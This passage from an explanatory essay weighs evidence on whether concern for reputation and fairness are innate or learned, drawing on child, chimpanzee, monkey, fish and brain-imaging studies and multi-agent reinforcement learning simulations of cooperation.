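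He also used to think people wanted approval from those they admired. He now thinks they want it from those with whom a lot seems to be at stake, whether or not they admire them, which is why a mediocre boss's praise can matter so much. His nine-year-old constantly tries to make his parents laugh, but hardly cared about the opinion of a four-year-old who idolised him.

### Imagined approval and pride

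Approval Reward can also work when Zoe isn't there. A predictor can respond to the thought of Zoe finding out what you did, just as it can respond to the word "spider", so imagining her reaction immediately gives you a faint version of the reward. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

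Byrnes considers pride to be this kind of self-administered reward. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans may enjoy wearing a pair alone at home, because thinking about yourself usually involves some idea of how you look to others. For example, the thought of yourself limping includes a view from outside, which the sensation of pain in your knee does not. Byrnes therefore thinks that thoughts about yourself feel good or bad largely according to what your friends and idols admire.

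Concern for reputation could also affect which desires people regard as their own. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends praise walking and find reading embarrassing, they will probably say they really want to walk but can't put down a stupid book. Among bookish friends, they might say they really want to read but are too restless.

Imagined approval could explain why someone might hesitate to keep a wallet found on an empty street. In Byrnes's example, Alice considers doing something her friend Bob disapproves of, and she is sure he will never find out. Byrnes thinks she would still be reluctant, at least a little and in the short term. He compares her to someone who feels anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing that it can't get out. Likewise, a person tempted to keep the wallet might picture a friend's disgust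 and feel bad, even though the friend will never know.

Approval Reward handles this case better than ordinary learned kindness does, because the thought itself triggers a reward and real encounters with friends keep the predictor trained. But the predictor should gradually learn to tell secret acts from public ones. People can also avoid the unpleasant thought by not dwelling on it, or by finding friends who don't mind. Byrnes himself sees reasons to expect people to break norms when they are confident they won't be caught. His theory therefore explains a slight pull towards honesty better than it explains decades of secret good deeds.

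Young children already seem to care about their reputation. In *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, children were less likely to cheat in a guessing game if they had heard that they had a good reputation, even though nobody was watching and cheating would have benefited them. But three- to five-year-olds lied more after hearing that they had a reputation for being smart. This suggests that hearing about their reputation made the children want to live up to it, not that it made them more honest in general.

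### Five-year-olds and chimpanzees under observation

An animal might behave differently in front of others because their company excites or distracts it, because they might reward or punish it later, or because it wants them to think well of it. Only the last is a concern for reputation for its own sake, but all three can produce similar behaviour.

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, tried to separate these possibilities. They gave 96 children aged about five a sheet to fill with stickers. In the stealing task, each child was one sticker short and could take the missing one from the sheet of another child, who would come later. In the helping task, each child had a spare sticker and could keep it or leave it for the next child. Half the children did their task alone. The others did it in front of a slightly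 older child from a different group at their day-care centre, who sat 1.5 metres away and listened to an audiobook so that the two wouldn't talk.

In the chimpanzee version, 14 subjects could pull a rope attached to a platform of food. Pulling brought the food within reach of a low-ranking female in the helping task and took it away from her in the stealing task. A high-ranking male watched half the sessions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the subjects stole or helped.

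| Subjects | Action | Observed | Unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Stole | 4% | 24% |
| Children | Helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees | Stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees | Helped | 34% | 36% |

The children stole much less when another child was watching, whereas the chimpanzees behaved almost identically in both conditions. Engelmann and colleagues had thought the chimpanzees might steal more in front of the male to look powerful. Byrnes proposes a separate inborn drive to be feared, which should also have made them steal more in front of him, but they didn't.

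The evidence about the children is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in stealing was statistically significant, but the difference in helping was only a trend (p = 0.07, one-tailed). This matters because an observer might just make a child more inhibited, which would reduce stealing but wouldn't increase helping. Fear of punishment would produce the same pattern, although Engelmann and colleagues chose a child as the observer to make that fear less likely.

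What children say after sharing is better evidence. In *Being honest won't pay*, children of around five divided stickers between themselves and an anonymous child, and kept more for themselves. When another child later asked how many they had given away, they exaggerated. Inhibition can't explain the exaggeration, because the sharing was already over and the lie served only to change what the listener thought. The lie may still have been a means to something else, such as being invited to play.

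The chimpanzee experiment also has weaknesses. A child who stole a sticker could finish the sheet, but a chimpanzee who "stole" food got nothing, because the platform moved it out of everyone's reach. Engelmann and colleagues chose this design because they expected chimpanzees to take food from a low-ranking animal nearly every time if they could eat it. The chimpanzees therefore had little temptation to resist. The male may also not have cared what happened to the female's food, and with only 14 subjects the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

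*Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers*, a newsletter report from October 2026, describes an experiment at a sanctuary in Uganda that offered a stronger temptation but tested the effect of friendship rather than observers. Chimpanzees could pull a rope to take a tray of pineapple from another chimpanzee and eat it. They always pulled when nobody was at the tray, and held back more often when the other chimpanzee was a friend. Something like Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting could explain this, but they might also have wanted to avoid damaging a useful friendship. To test for a concern with reputation, researchers could have a third chimpanzee, a friend of the potential thief, watch.

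### Animals that react to an audience

*Audience effects in sooty mangabey agonistic behavior* says researchers have found that all kinds of animals, from insects to mammals, behave differently when others are present. Thomas langurs, a species of monkey, keep giving alarm calls about a predator until every other member of the group has called back. In Reynaud, Guedj and colleagues' (2015) *Social Facilitation of Cognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, seven monkeys touched images on a screen to get food. They did better in front of a spectator than alone, and the spectator improved their performance as much as another monkey doing the same task did. The spectator could have done this merely by making the monkeys more alert.

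The most detailed positive result for chimpanzees has the same problem. *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees* (Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto, 2024) analysed more than 9,000 sessions in which six chimpanzees in Japan touched numerals on a screen in ascending order. The easiest task used consecutive numerals, while the hardest used nonconsecutive ones, and squares covered the rest once the chimpanzee touched the first. Each additional experimenter in the room lowered the odds of success on the easiest task by roughly 5 to 11%, but raised them on the hardest by about 2 to 6%. The number of unfamiliar people made no significant difference.

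Lin and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees may care more about what familiar people think of them. But they also offer stress, distraction and greater motivation to get food as explanations, none of which requires an interest in people's opinions. The experimenters sometimes gave the chimpanzees extra food and encouragement between sessions, so their presence may have signalled treats. The study also had no condition without humans, because somebody had to run the equipment. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about reputation from these data.

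*Chimpanzees' working memory is not affected by the presence and activity*, by contrast, found that zoo visitors had no effect on the animals' memory. The chimpanzees in Japan knew their experimenters well, which might explain the difference. Overall, the newer studies show that some chimpanzees notice who is in the room, but not that they want to impress anyone.

Chimpanzees form opinions of others. They prefer to work with partners who have cooperated well with them before. In Brocard, Berton and colleagues' (2025) *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, chimpanzees and people watched actors on a touchscreen treat others well or badly, then chose between the actors. The two species did not differ in their choices. But an animal can judge its companions without realising, or caring, that they are also judging it.

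### Cleaner fish

The clearest animal example of reputation-like behaviour comes from the cleaner wrasse, which is surprising because chimpanzees have much larger brains than fish. This small reef fish eats parasites off larger fish, its clients, but it prefers their nutritious mucus, and eating that harms the client. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Ana Pinto and her co-workers found in 2011 that cleaners behave more cooperatively in front of an audience.

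A cleaner can do this without a model of its clients' minds or a desire for approval. Suppose a parasite is worth 1 to it and a bite of mucus 1.5. When no other client is nearby, the bite is worth more. Now suppose a second client is watching, and it will swim away if it sees a bite but provide a meal worth 2 if it stays. Biting still brings 1.5, but eating the parasite brings 1 + 2 = 3. A fish that follows the learning rule could discover this from its own meals, with hunger as its only innate drive and the presence of a watcher as a cue. An inborn rule to cooperate in front of onlookers would have the same effect.

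The learning view can explain this kind of reputation management well, and much of the human kind too, when a good name brings jobs, friends or customers. But the fish has no reason to behave well in private. Expected benefits can also explain the children's exaggerations, but they don't as easily explain why a good reputation made children cheat less when nobody was watching.

### Money and praise in the striatum

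Brain scans may help show whether approval is rewarding in itself. Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato reported in 2008 that the striatum responds both to money and to learning that others think well of you. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a review, cites this result and a later study that also found more striatal activity when people gained a good reputation. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* also compared responses to money and reputation. Participants played a card game in which they could win larger or smaller amounts of money. In a second task, they saw words that they believed other people had used to describe them, some more flattering than others. Participants' social media use was predicted by how much more part of the striatum responded to their own gains in reputation than to other people's.

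These results show that people value a good reputation, but not how they came to value it. The striatum responds both to money, a response that must be learned, and to juice, whose sweetness is rewarding from birth, so its response to praise could be either learned or innate. *Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* lists juice, money and approval among the things whose value the same circuitry represents.

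Under the learning rule, a reward from the hypothalamus and a learned cue that predicts one both change the brain's estimate of how good things are, which the striatum helps to compute. Praise should therefore activate the striatum under all three views, so this activation can't distinguish between them. Researchers would learn more by recording from the hypothalamus, which should respond directly to approval only if social reward is inborn, or by testing whether someone's approval loses its value when it never leads to anything else.

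### Simulated players with a built-in concern for reputation

Researchers can add a wish for approval to a simulated agent, though they can't remove it from a person. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) did this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, using a game called Clean Up. Five players collect apples, worth one point each, in an orchard. As pollution slowly builds up in a river some distance away, the apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. A player can clean the river but can't pick apples at the same time, so each player is better off if someone else does the cleaning.

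The agents received points for apples plus an internal reward:

internal reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The internal reward penalizes the agent for cleaning less than average, weighted by α, and for cleaning more than average, weighted by β. McKee and colleagues set α between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. If the average is 10, α is 2.7 and β is 0.18, an agent that has cleaned 6 units loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8, while one that has cleaned 14 loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. The internal reward is never positive, so an agent can avoid something like shame but can't earn anything like pride.

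McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents with information about how much each player had cleaned, and another 120 with this information scrambled. They also had 120 people play both a version with this information and an anonymous version, in which the other players all had the same colour on screen and nobody could see how much the others had contributed.

Both the people and the agents cleaned more and collected more apples when players were identifiable. They also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. The turn-taking is the more impressive match, because the internal reward depends only on how much an agent cleans, not when or where.

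The agents in the anonymous version still had the built-in motive but lacked the information it depends on, so the comparison doesn't show what agents do without the motive. That evidence has to come from other experiments. A newer account of the same work, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reports that most learning algorithms don't cooperate in Clean Up at all, and that purely selfish agents who start with no knowledge fail in such dilemmas unless modified. Using a different model, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly found that giving agents reputations others could act on wasn't enough to make them cooperate, but adding internal rewards was.

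Selfish agents probably fail because they never discover that cleaning is worthwhile. An untrained agent that goes to the river alone gives up apples and can't keep the river clean by itself, so it learns to stay in the orchard. By the end of training, the internal penalties in Clean Up were very small compared with the points from apples. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the penalties mainly led agents to try something they would otherwise have missed.

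Byrnes gives a similar reason why evolution might have built in a wish for approval. A perfect planner wouldn't need one, because it could work out when to seek approval. But people plan badly, especially when they are young, so those who enjoy approval for its own sake may end up with more allies. Similarly, he points out that people who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the consequences.

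This is a good argument that an inborn motive would be useful, but the simulations don't show that humans have one. The designers gave every agent a number for each player's contribution, so the agents never had to work out what counts as good behaviour. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation. Genes can't supply such a measure for norms that differ between cultures, so the simulations bypass the symbol grounding problem. The agents also have no information about what others think of them, since the penalty depends only on the cleaning.

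The failure of selfish agents is also weaker evidence against the learning view than it seems, because they learned among beginners as selfish as themselves, whereas children grow up among adults who feed, praise and scold them. Agents have learned to cooperate in Clean Up without a built-in concern for reputation, when they were rewarded for influencing what others did next. This reward resembles Cannell's empowerment. Hughes and colleagues reply that anonymity shouldn't affect such agents, though it clearly affected the human players. They don't claim that a motive for reputation is the only possible explanation.

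### What chimpanzees might lack

If mice have even part of Byrnes's circuit, chimpanzees probably have it too. So why did an observer make so little difference to them?

Chimpanzees may lack a good enough model of other minds. Engelmann and colleagues think that chimpanzees can't represent the thought that someone else is evaluating their intentions, and *No good deed goes unpunished* argues that managing a reputation takes more than reading intentions in the simple way that apes probably can. You have to predict how others will interpret your motives, which may differ from what your actions suggest. This explanation suits the learning view best, since the inborn circuit could then be identical in humans and chimpanzees.

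However, Approval Reward shouldn't need such sophisticated reasoning to get started. A chimpanzee with the circuit would feel good when a groupmate turned to it and looked pleased, so it would only have to learn which actions have that effect. It would need a richer model to predict how someone will react to an action they have never seen, or to worry about what absent groupmates might hear. Chimpanzees also take some account of what others know. In a field experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos tended to consider whether their companions already knew about a danger before giving an alarm call. The two species still called in different circumstances, which the researchers attributed to motivation more than to intelligence.

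Alternatively, chimpanzees may have the same circuit with different settings, as the adjusted-circuit view would suggest. In many primates, a stare is a threat. If being watched makes a chimpanzee wary, the friend-or-enemy setting may drop towards zero or below just when a human would be most eager to please. An alpha male would then be a poor choice of observer, and a mother or close ally might have more effect. Or chimpanzees may lack part of the circuit, such as the readout of another's feelings or its connection to the detection of eye contact, as the new-circuit view would suggest.

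The difference could also lie in how others react to helping. Parents smile at a toddler who shares a biscuit with a stranger. If chimpanzees rarely show pleasure when one groupmate helps another, even a chimpanzee with a fully human circuit would have no such reactions to learn from. Researchers could test whether chimpanzees will work, without a food reward, to make a familiar groupmate turn to them with a friendly expression. If they will, researchers could then make that expression follow whenever they help a third animal. If the chimpanzees then helped more when the groupmate was watching, they would have lacked only the experience. If they would not work to see the expression even on the face of their closest ally, the circuit itself would be the more likely cause.

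Experiments with pictures of eyes allow a rough comparison between children and chimpanzees. *Early Reputation Management* found that three-year-olds were more generous after exposure to eyes. Most children can't reason about what one person thinks another is thinking until they are about five, so concern for reputation may begin to appear before the sophisticated model of other minds that chimpanzees are supposed to lack. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which pictures of chimpanzees with prominent eyes had no overall effect on whether chimpanzees took food. Together, these results favour a difference in the circuit over a difference in the world model, but only slightly, because three-year-olds have already had years of experience with adults who look at them when praising or scolding them.

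## Fairness and social norms

Suppose an adult gives Ann one biscuit and Ben four. Ann may object because she has less (disadvantageous inequity aversion). Ben may feel uncomfortable because he has more, and give one to Ann (advantageous inequity aversion). Cara, who gets no biscuits however they are shared, may give up something of her own to punish the adult for the unequal split (third-party punishment). People call all three reactions a sense of fairness, but a child or an animal could have Ann's reaction without Ben's or Cara's.

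Ann's reaction is the easiest to explain, since a more equal split would give her more biscuits. Ben and Cara act against their immediate interests. Approval Reward could motivate them if people they admire dislike unequal splits, but it doesn't explain why anyone disliked unequal splits in the first place.

### An unfair offer as a broken expectation

Economists study Ann's reaction with the ultimatum game. In this two-player game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, say £10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. But Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) note in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* that human proposers typically offer 40 to 50%, and human responders routinely reject offers under 20%.

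On the learning account, a norm is an expectation people have learned from earlier dealings, and a breach of it is a negative prediction error. If a responder has learned to expect £4 and is offered £2, the error is −£2, so the offer disappoints even though £2 is better than nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the expectation then falls to £3, and another offer of £2 would lower it to £2.50. In a society where everyone offered £2, people would eventually stop being disappointed by it.

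In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange* (2013), Ting Xiang, Terry Lohrenz and Read Montague accustomed some responders to high offers and others to low ones, then made both groups identical offers. The groups rejected these offers at different rates. Activity in the striatum and the insula, a fold of cortex involved in bodily feelings, tracked the difference between the actual and the expected offer. So people learn at least part of what they count as a fair offer and can revise it within a single session.

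But disappointment doesn't explain why anyone rejects the offer. Rejecting it brings £0, which is £4 less than the responder expected, so a simple learner should take the £2 despite being disappointed. It would refuse only if refusing had been rewarded before. Suppose that refusing £2 today persuades the same person to offer £4 instead of £2 in future. With a discount γ of 0.9, the improvement in the next offer is worth 0.9 × 2 = £1.80 now, and the improvement in the one after that is worth 0.81 × 2 = £1.62. Together they exceed the £2 lost, so refusing is worthwhile if the two will bargain at least twice more. Children bargain with the same siblings and classmates every day, so they have many chances to learn this. The habit might then carry over to a single game with a stranger, although, as with the wallet on the empty street, a person with a good world model can see that refusing won't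 bring better offers this time.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simpler explanation in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). In their model, people dislike inequality itself:

satisfaction = own − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0)

Here "own" and "other" are the two players' shares, e is how much a person minds having less, and g is how much they mind having more. If e is 0.5, accepting £2 out of £10 gives 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from rejecting it. Accepting £3 gives 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder takes it. The formula doesn't specify whether e and g are innate or learned.

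The formula also doesn't account for the options a proposer turned down. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers only two options, one of which was always 8/2, meaning eight for the proposer and two for the responder. Responders rejected 8/2 in 44% of cases when the alternative was an equal split, but in only 9% when it was 10/0. The formula can't explain this difference because it gives 8/2 the same value in both games. Responders seem to compare the offer with what they could reasonably have expected from that proposer, which fits the learning account better than a fixed dislike of inequality.

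### Chimpanzees in the same game

Jensen and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with 11 chimpanzees, using raisins. The proposer chose one of two trays and pulled it halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat. If the responder left it alone for a minute, neither got anything. The table compares how often people and chimpanzees rejected the 8/2 offer.

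| The proposer's other option | People | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 27% | 7% |
| 8/2 again | 18% | 11% |
| 10/0 | 9% | 14% |

The chimpanzees accepted nearly every offer, and the small differences between games were the opposite of those seen in humans. They also didn't seem upset, showing tantrums or similar displays in under 2% of trials, whereas the same animals had done so 40% of the time in an earlier study in which they lost food they already had.

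However, the chimpanzees could reject an offer only by doing nothing, which they find hard. When the proposer chose 10/0, responders pulled the tray in more than half the trials, although they got no raisins for it. Their willingness to pull for two raisins therefore isn't strong evidence that they found the division acceptable.

In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) let responders (six chimpanzees and three bonobos) turn down an offer in some sessions by opening a compartment with food of their own. For example, a proposer might choose between keeping five pieces and giving one, or splitting them three each, while the responder's compartment held two. Responders opened the compartment more often after a selfish offer, and proposers made selfish offers less often when the compartment held food. When it was empty, responders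 accepted almost any offer.

Competition had a similar effect in a later experiment. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) found that chimpanzees raised their offers over successive trials when two proposers competed for one responder. Apes can evidently learn to share more fairly when low offers lose them food, much as a cleaner fish can learn to stop biting its clients when others are watching. This doesn't show that apes dislike inequality, because a chimpanzee that only wanted more food for itself would also learn to raise its offers.

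Chimpanzees haven't shown third-party punishment either. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Katrin Riedl, Jensen and colleagues let dominant chimpanzees punish a thief by making its food inaccessible. The dominant chimpanzees did so when the thief had stolen from them, but not when it had stolen from another chimpanzee, even a relative.

### Grapes, cucumber and disappointment

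The best-known evidence that animals care about fairness comes from capuchin monkeys. Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, trained them to hand back a small stone in exchange for food. When two neighbours both got cucumber, they exchanged readily. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often kept the stone or refused the cucumber, and sometimes threw the stone or cucumber out of the cage. The monkeys refused most often when the neighbour got a grape without handing over a stone.

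Only five females showed the effect. They also refused cucumber more often when the experimenter put a grape in an empty neighbouring cage, with no monkey there to receive it. This suggests that seeing the grape made cucumber disappointing. In the learning rule, the grape raises the expected reward V, so the cucumber then produces a negative error. Brosnan and de Waal replied that a partner still made a difference, because refusals fell during a session with an empty cage but tended to rise when another monkey was eating the grapes.

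*Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* (Engelmann, Clift and colleagues, 2017) proposes that chimpanzees refuse poor food because they are disappointed in the experimenter. Nine chimpanzees each exchanged a tool for poor food while better food went to the place next door. Either a person or a machine handed out the food, and there was either another chimpanzee next door or nobody. If the subjects objected to getting less than a neighbour, they should have refused more often when they had one.

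The chimpanzees refused food 26.1% of the time when a person distributed it and 2.4% of the time when a machine did. Having a neighbour present didn't increase refusals, and with a human distributor the chimpanzees refused more often when they were alone. They rarely protested at the person or begged, so they probably weren't just trying to get better food. They resembled a human responder who compares an offer with what the proposer could have offered, not with anyone else's share. But each chimpanzee faced only the person or only the machine, so the comparison between the two depends on very few animals.

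Single experiments of this size can't settle much. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, therefore combined the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Engelmann was also on this team. They asked whether animals refused more when a partner was treated better, whether they refused more when better food was visible, and whether the partner's better treatment had an effect beyond the sight of the food. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

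| Comparison | Effect on the odds of refusing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | × 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against none on show | × 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | × 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last comparison is the most informative. Across 17 studies, animals reacted no differently on average when another animal received the better food than when the experimenter only displayed it. Ritov and colleagues add that people tested with equivalent procedures do react to the comparison with a partner as well as to disappointment.

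This doesn't quite prove that animals lack Ann's reaction. The interval is still consistent with a partner raising the odds of refusing by about 40%, and one species could differ from the rest. The analysis also left out cooperative tasks and all the research on dogs, which uses a different measure. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reviews tests of more than 140 dogs, which didn't mind getting worse food than a partner but reacted badly to getting none when the partner was rewarded. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* reports more stress and aggression in monkeys that had cooperated and then received the smaller reward, though they may just have expected the larger one.

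Bonobos are the most interesting possible exception. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six bonobos and added data from an earlier experiment, for a total of nine. The odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. The team then repeated the experiment with either a person or a machine giving out the food. Bonobos refused most often when the machine gave a partner better food, which disappointment in a person can't explain.

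They didn't refuse more when a person gave the partner better food, although the same situation had produced refusals in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and only three bonobos were tested with the machine. If the result holds up, Ann's reaction may predate the human lineage, which would give the adjusted-circuit view some support. For now, the evidence is weak, and a much larger set of results is negative.

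### Children in seven societies

Children react to a partner's share at an age when their planning is still poor in many ways. *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) compared how children and nine chimpanzees responded to unequal amounts. The children objected to getting less and to getting more, but only when there was another child to compare themselves with. Ulber and colleagues found that the chimpanzees cared only about how much they got themselves, with or without a partner.

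The largest comparison of societies is *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015) by Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat facing each other with sweets on a tray between them. One child could pull a green handle to give each child the sweets on their side, or a red handle to give neither child any. In some pairs the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and in others the reverse.

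By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were giving up their one sweet to stop the other child from getting four. Only children in Canada, Uganda and the United States also gave up four sweets when the other child would get one, and they began doing so at a later age.

Ben's reaction therefore depends heavily on upbringing, as the learning view predicts. Ann's appears everywhere, so it could be innate, but children everywhere could also learn it, because in every society they have rivals for food and attention and often go without when someone else takes the larger share. Refusing one sweet to deprive someone of four may also have more to do with rivalry than with fairness, since the same choice would appeal to a child who simply hates to lose.

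Experiments with babies seemed to avoid this problem, because babies have had less time to learn. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Afterwards, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies favour helpers before they can talk, a preference for good behaviour might be inborn.

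ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, tried to replicate the result with a much larger sample. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. The helper was chosen by 49.34% of infants, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object without eyes, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

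This kind of evidence had supported the new-circuit view, which implies that social motives should appear before rewards could have taught them. The replication removes one of the strongest reasons for thinking that babies under a year old already judge how others behave. It doesn't refute the view, because an innate preference can mature later, as some do at puberty. It also tested only the hill scene, which is about helping and not about equal shares.

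### Born to follow norms, or brought up to

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on several of these chimpanzee experiments, thinks evolution gave humans cooperative motives that apes lack. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he argues that early humans came to depend on partners to get food. Someone who took too much would have trouble finding another partner, so natural selection favoured people who cared about their partners and regarded them as equally deserving. As groups grew, people's sense of "we" expanded from their partners to everyone who shared the group's way of doing things.

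The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others have a related theory that humans evolved a norm psychology. Once groups began to punish people who broke their rules, those who learned rules quickly and cared about following them had more children. People would therefore inherit a readiness to look for norms, follow them and resent those who don't, but they would learn the norms themselves from their culture.

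Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, rejects the view that humans evolved specialised machinery for norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she divides normative behaviour into complying with rules, enforcing them and talking about them. She attributes some of this behaviour to simple learning processes that humans share with many other species, and the rest to explicit thought about rules, which she believes children learn from other people, much as they learn to read. Literate adults have specialised skills and brain areas for reading, although no one thinks humans evolved a reading circuit.

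Heyes takes more than hunger and pain to be inherited. According to *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, she also includes social motivation and tolerance, some rough biases in attention, and general processes such as associative learning. An inborn liking for company or for smiles would fit easily into this list. Her dispute with Henrich is mainly about whether thinking about norms needs its own inherited mechanisms, and someone could agree with her while thinking that humans have stronger inborn social rewards than chimpanzees do. Her position is therefore compatible with both the adjusted-circuit view and a broad version of the learning view.

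Some of Tomasello's best evidence for his claim about motives comes from toddlers. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Felix Warneken and Tomasello gave some toddlers a small reward each time they helped an adult pick up a dropped object. When the rewards stopped, these toddlers helped less than those who had never received any. The simple learning rule predicts that they would help more at first, because rewarded help should have gained extra value that takes time to fade. The toddlers seem to have had some other reason for helping, which the reward weakened. That reason could have been an inborn motive, but they might also have learned it from their parents' smiles during their first twenty months.

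Young children enforce rules, too. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a made-up game. When a puppet played it differently, many children protested, and the three-year-olds sometimes told the puppet what it was supposed to do. The puppet's mistake harmed nobody, so sympathy with a victim can't explain the protests. Heyes could reply that a three-year-old has heard "not like that" thousands of times and is repeating a familiar routine.

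Bailey House and colleagues (2020) found better evidence for Henrich's theory in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. In eight societies, children's responsiveness to new information about what was right developed in much the same way during middle childhood, although adults in these societies behaved very differently. One would expect this pattern if children inherit a readiness to learn local rules, but also if every society begins to demand more of children at about that age. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to find a society where adults rarely correct children and see whether the children's interest in norms develops later.

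Henrich's theory also has trouble explaining how the process started. Natural selection could favour a talent for learning norms only if norms already mattered, so something simpler must have come first. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* suggests that this was ordinary approval and disapproval, perhaps expressed in grunts and cries before people had much language. A child who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating them may die, whereas a scolding teaches the same lesson safely and immediately. On this account, reinforcement spread the first norms without any adaptation for learning them, and selection may later have made people more sensitive to approval.

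### How punishment could begin

Approval Reward easily explains why people obey a norm that their friends care about, but one reader of Byrnes's work doubted that it could explain why people punish others for breaking the norm. If my friends value honesty, being honest will please them. Punishing a liar will please them only if they take it as a sign that I value honesty too, and they will do that only if they have already seen people punish what they dislike. So the wish for approval could keep existing enforcement going, but in a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, no one could expect approval for it, and no one would begin.

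Concern for victims might lead people to punish norm violations that hurt someone, but people also punish violations that have no victim, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

Byrnes replied with a two-step model, whose first step involves no norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth's push for sushi could spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's friend-or-enemy setting for Beth drifts towards "enemy". Alice gets angry and may enjoy seeing Beth upset, which naturally leads her to punish Beth. Everyone who watches such quarrels learns that people get angry with those who do things they dislike.

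In the second step, people use this pattern. Carol admires Doris, and Doris loves baggy jeans. Ella turns up in tight ones. If Carol mocks Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol really cares about baggy jeans, and Carol looks forward to Doris's approval. Carol may work herself up into real anger, or just act as an angry person would. No gene has to specify a dislike of tight jeans or even a desire to enforce norms.

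The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes, which Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out in detail. That gap is significant because the first step depends on it. Still, the step only requires an animal to get angry when another animal frustrates it, as chimpanzees clearly do. Early human hunting could have provided many occasions for this anger. When a group kills a large animal together, the hunters can all see who takes too much, and the others get less as a result. Each of them then has a selfish reason to object, and their objections look like collective punishment even though nobody is acting on anyone else's behalf.

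Carol's part of the story has some experimental support. In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Erin O'Brien (2007) let people pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated a third person badly. People paid much more when others would learn what they had done, but some still paid when their choice was anonymous. Imagined approval could explain the anonymous punishment, but so could anger on the victim's behalf or an inborn urge to punish.

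The two-step model also suggests why chimpanzees punish only those who steal from them. They have the anger in Byrnes's first step. To take the second step, a chimpanzee would have to want a groupmate's approval and foresee what the groupmate would infer from its anger. It might lack the desire, the foresight or both, and we can't tell which from the experiments on third-party punishment.

### Simulated agents that dislike inequality or learn from sanctions

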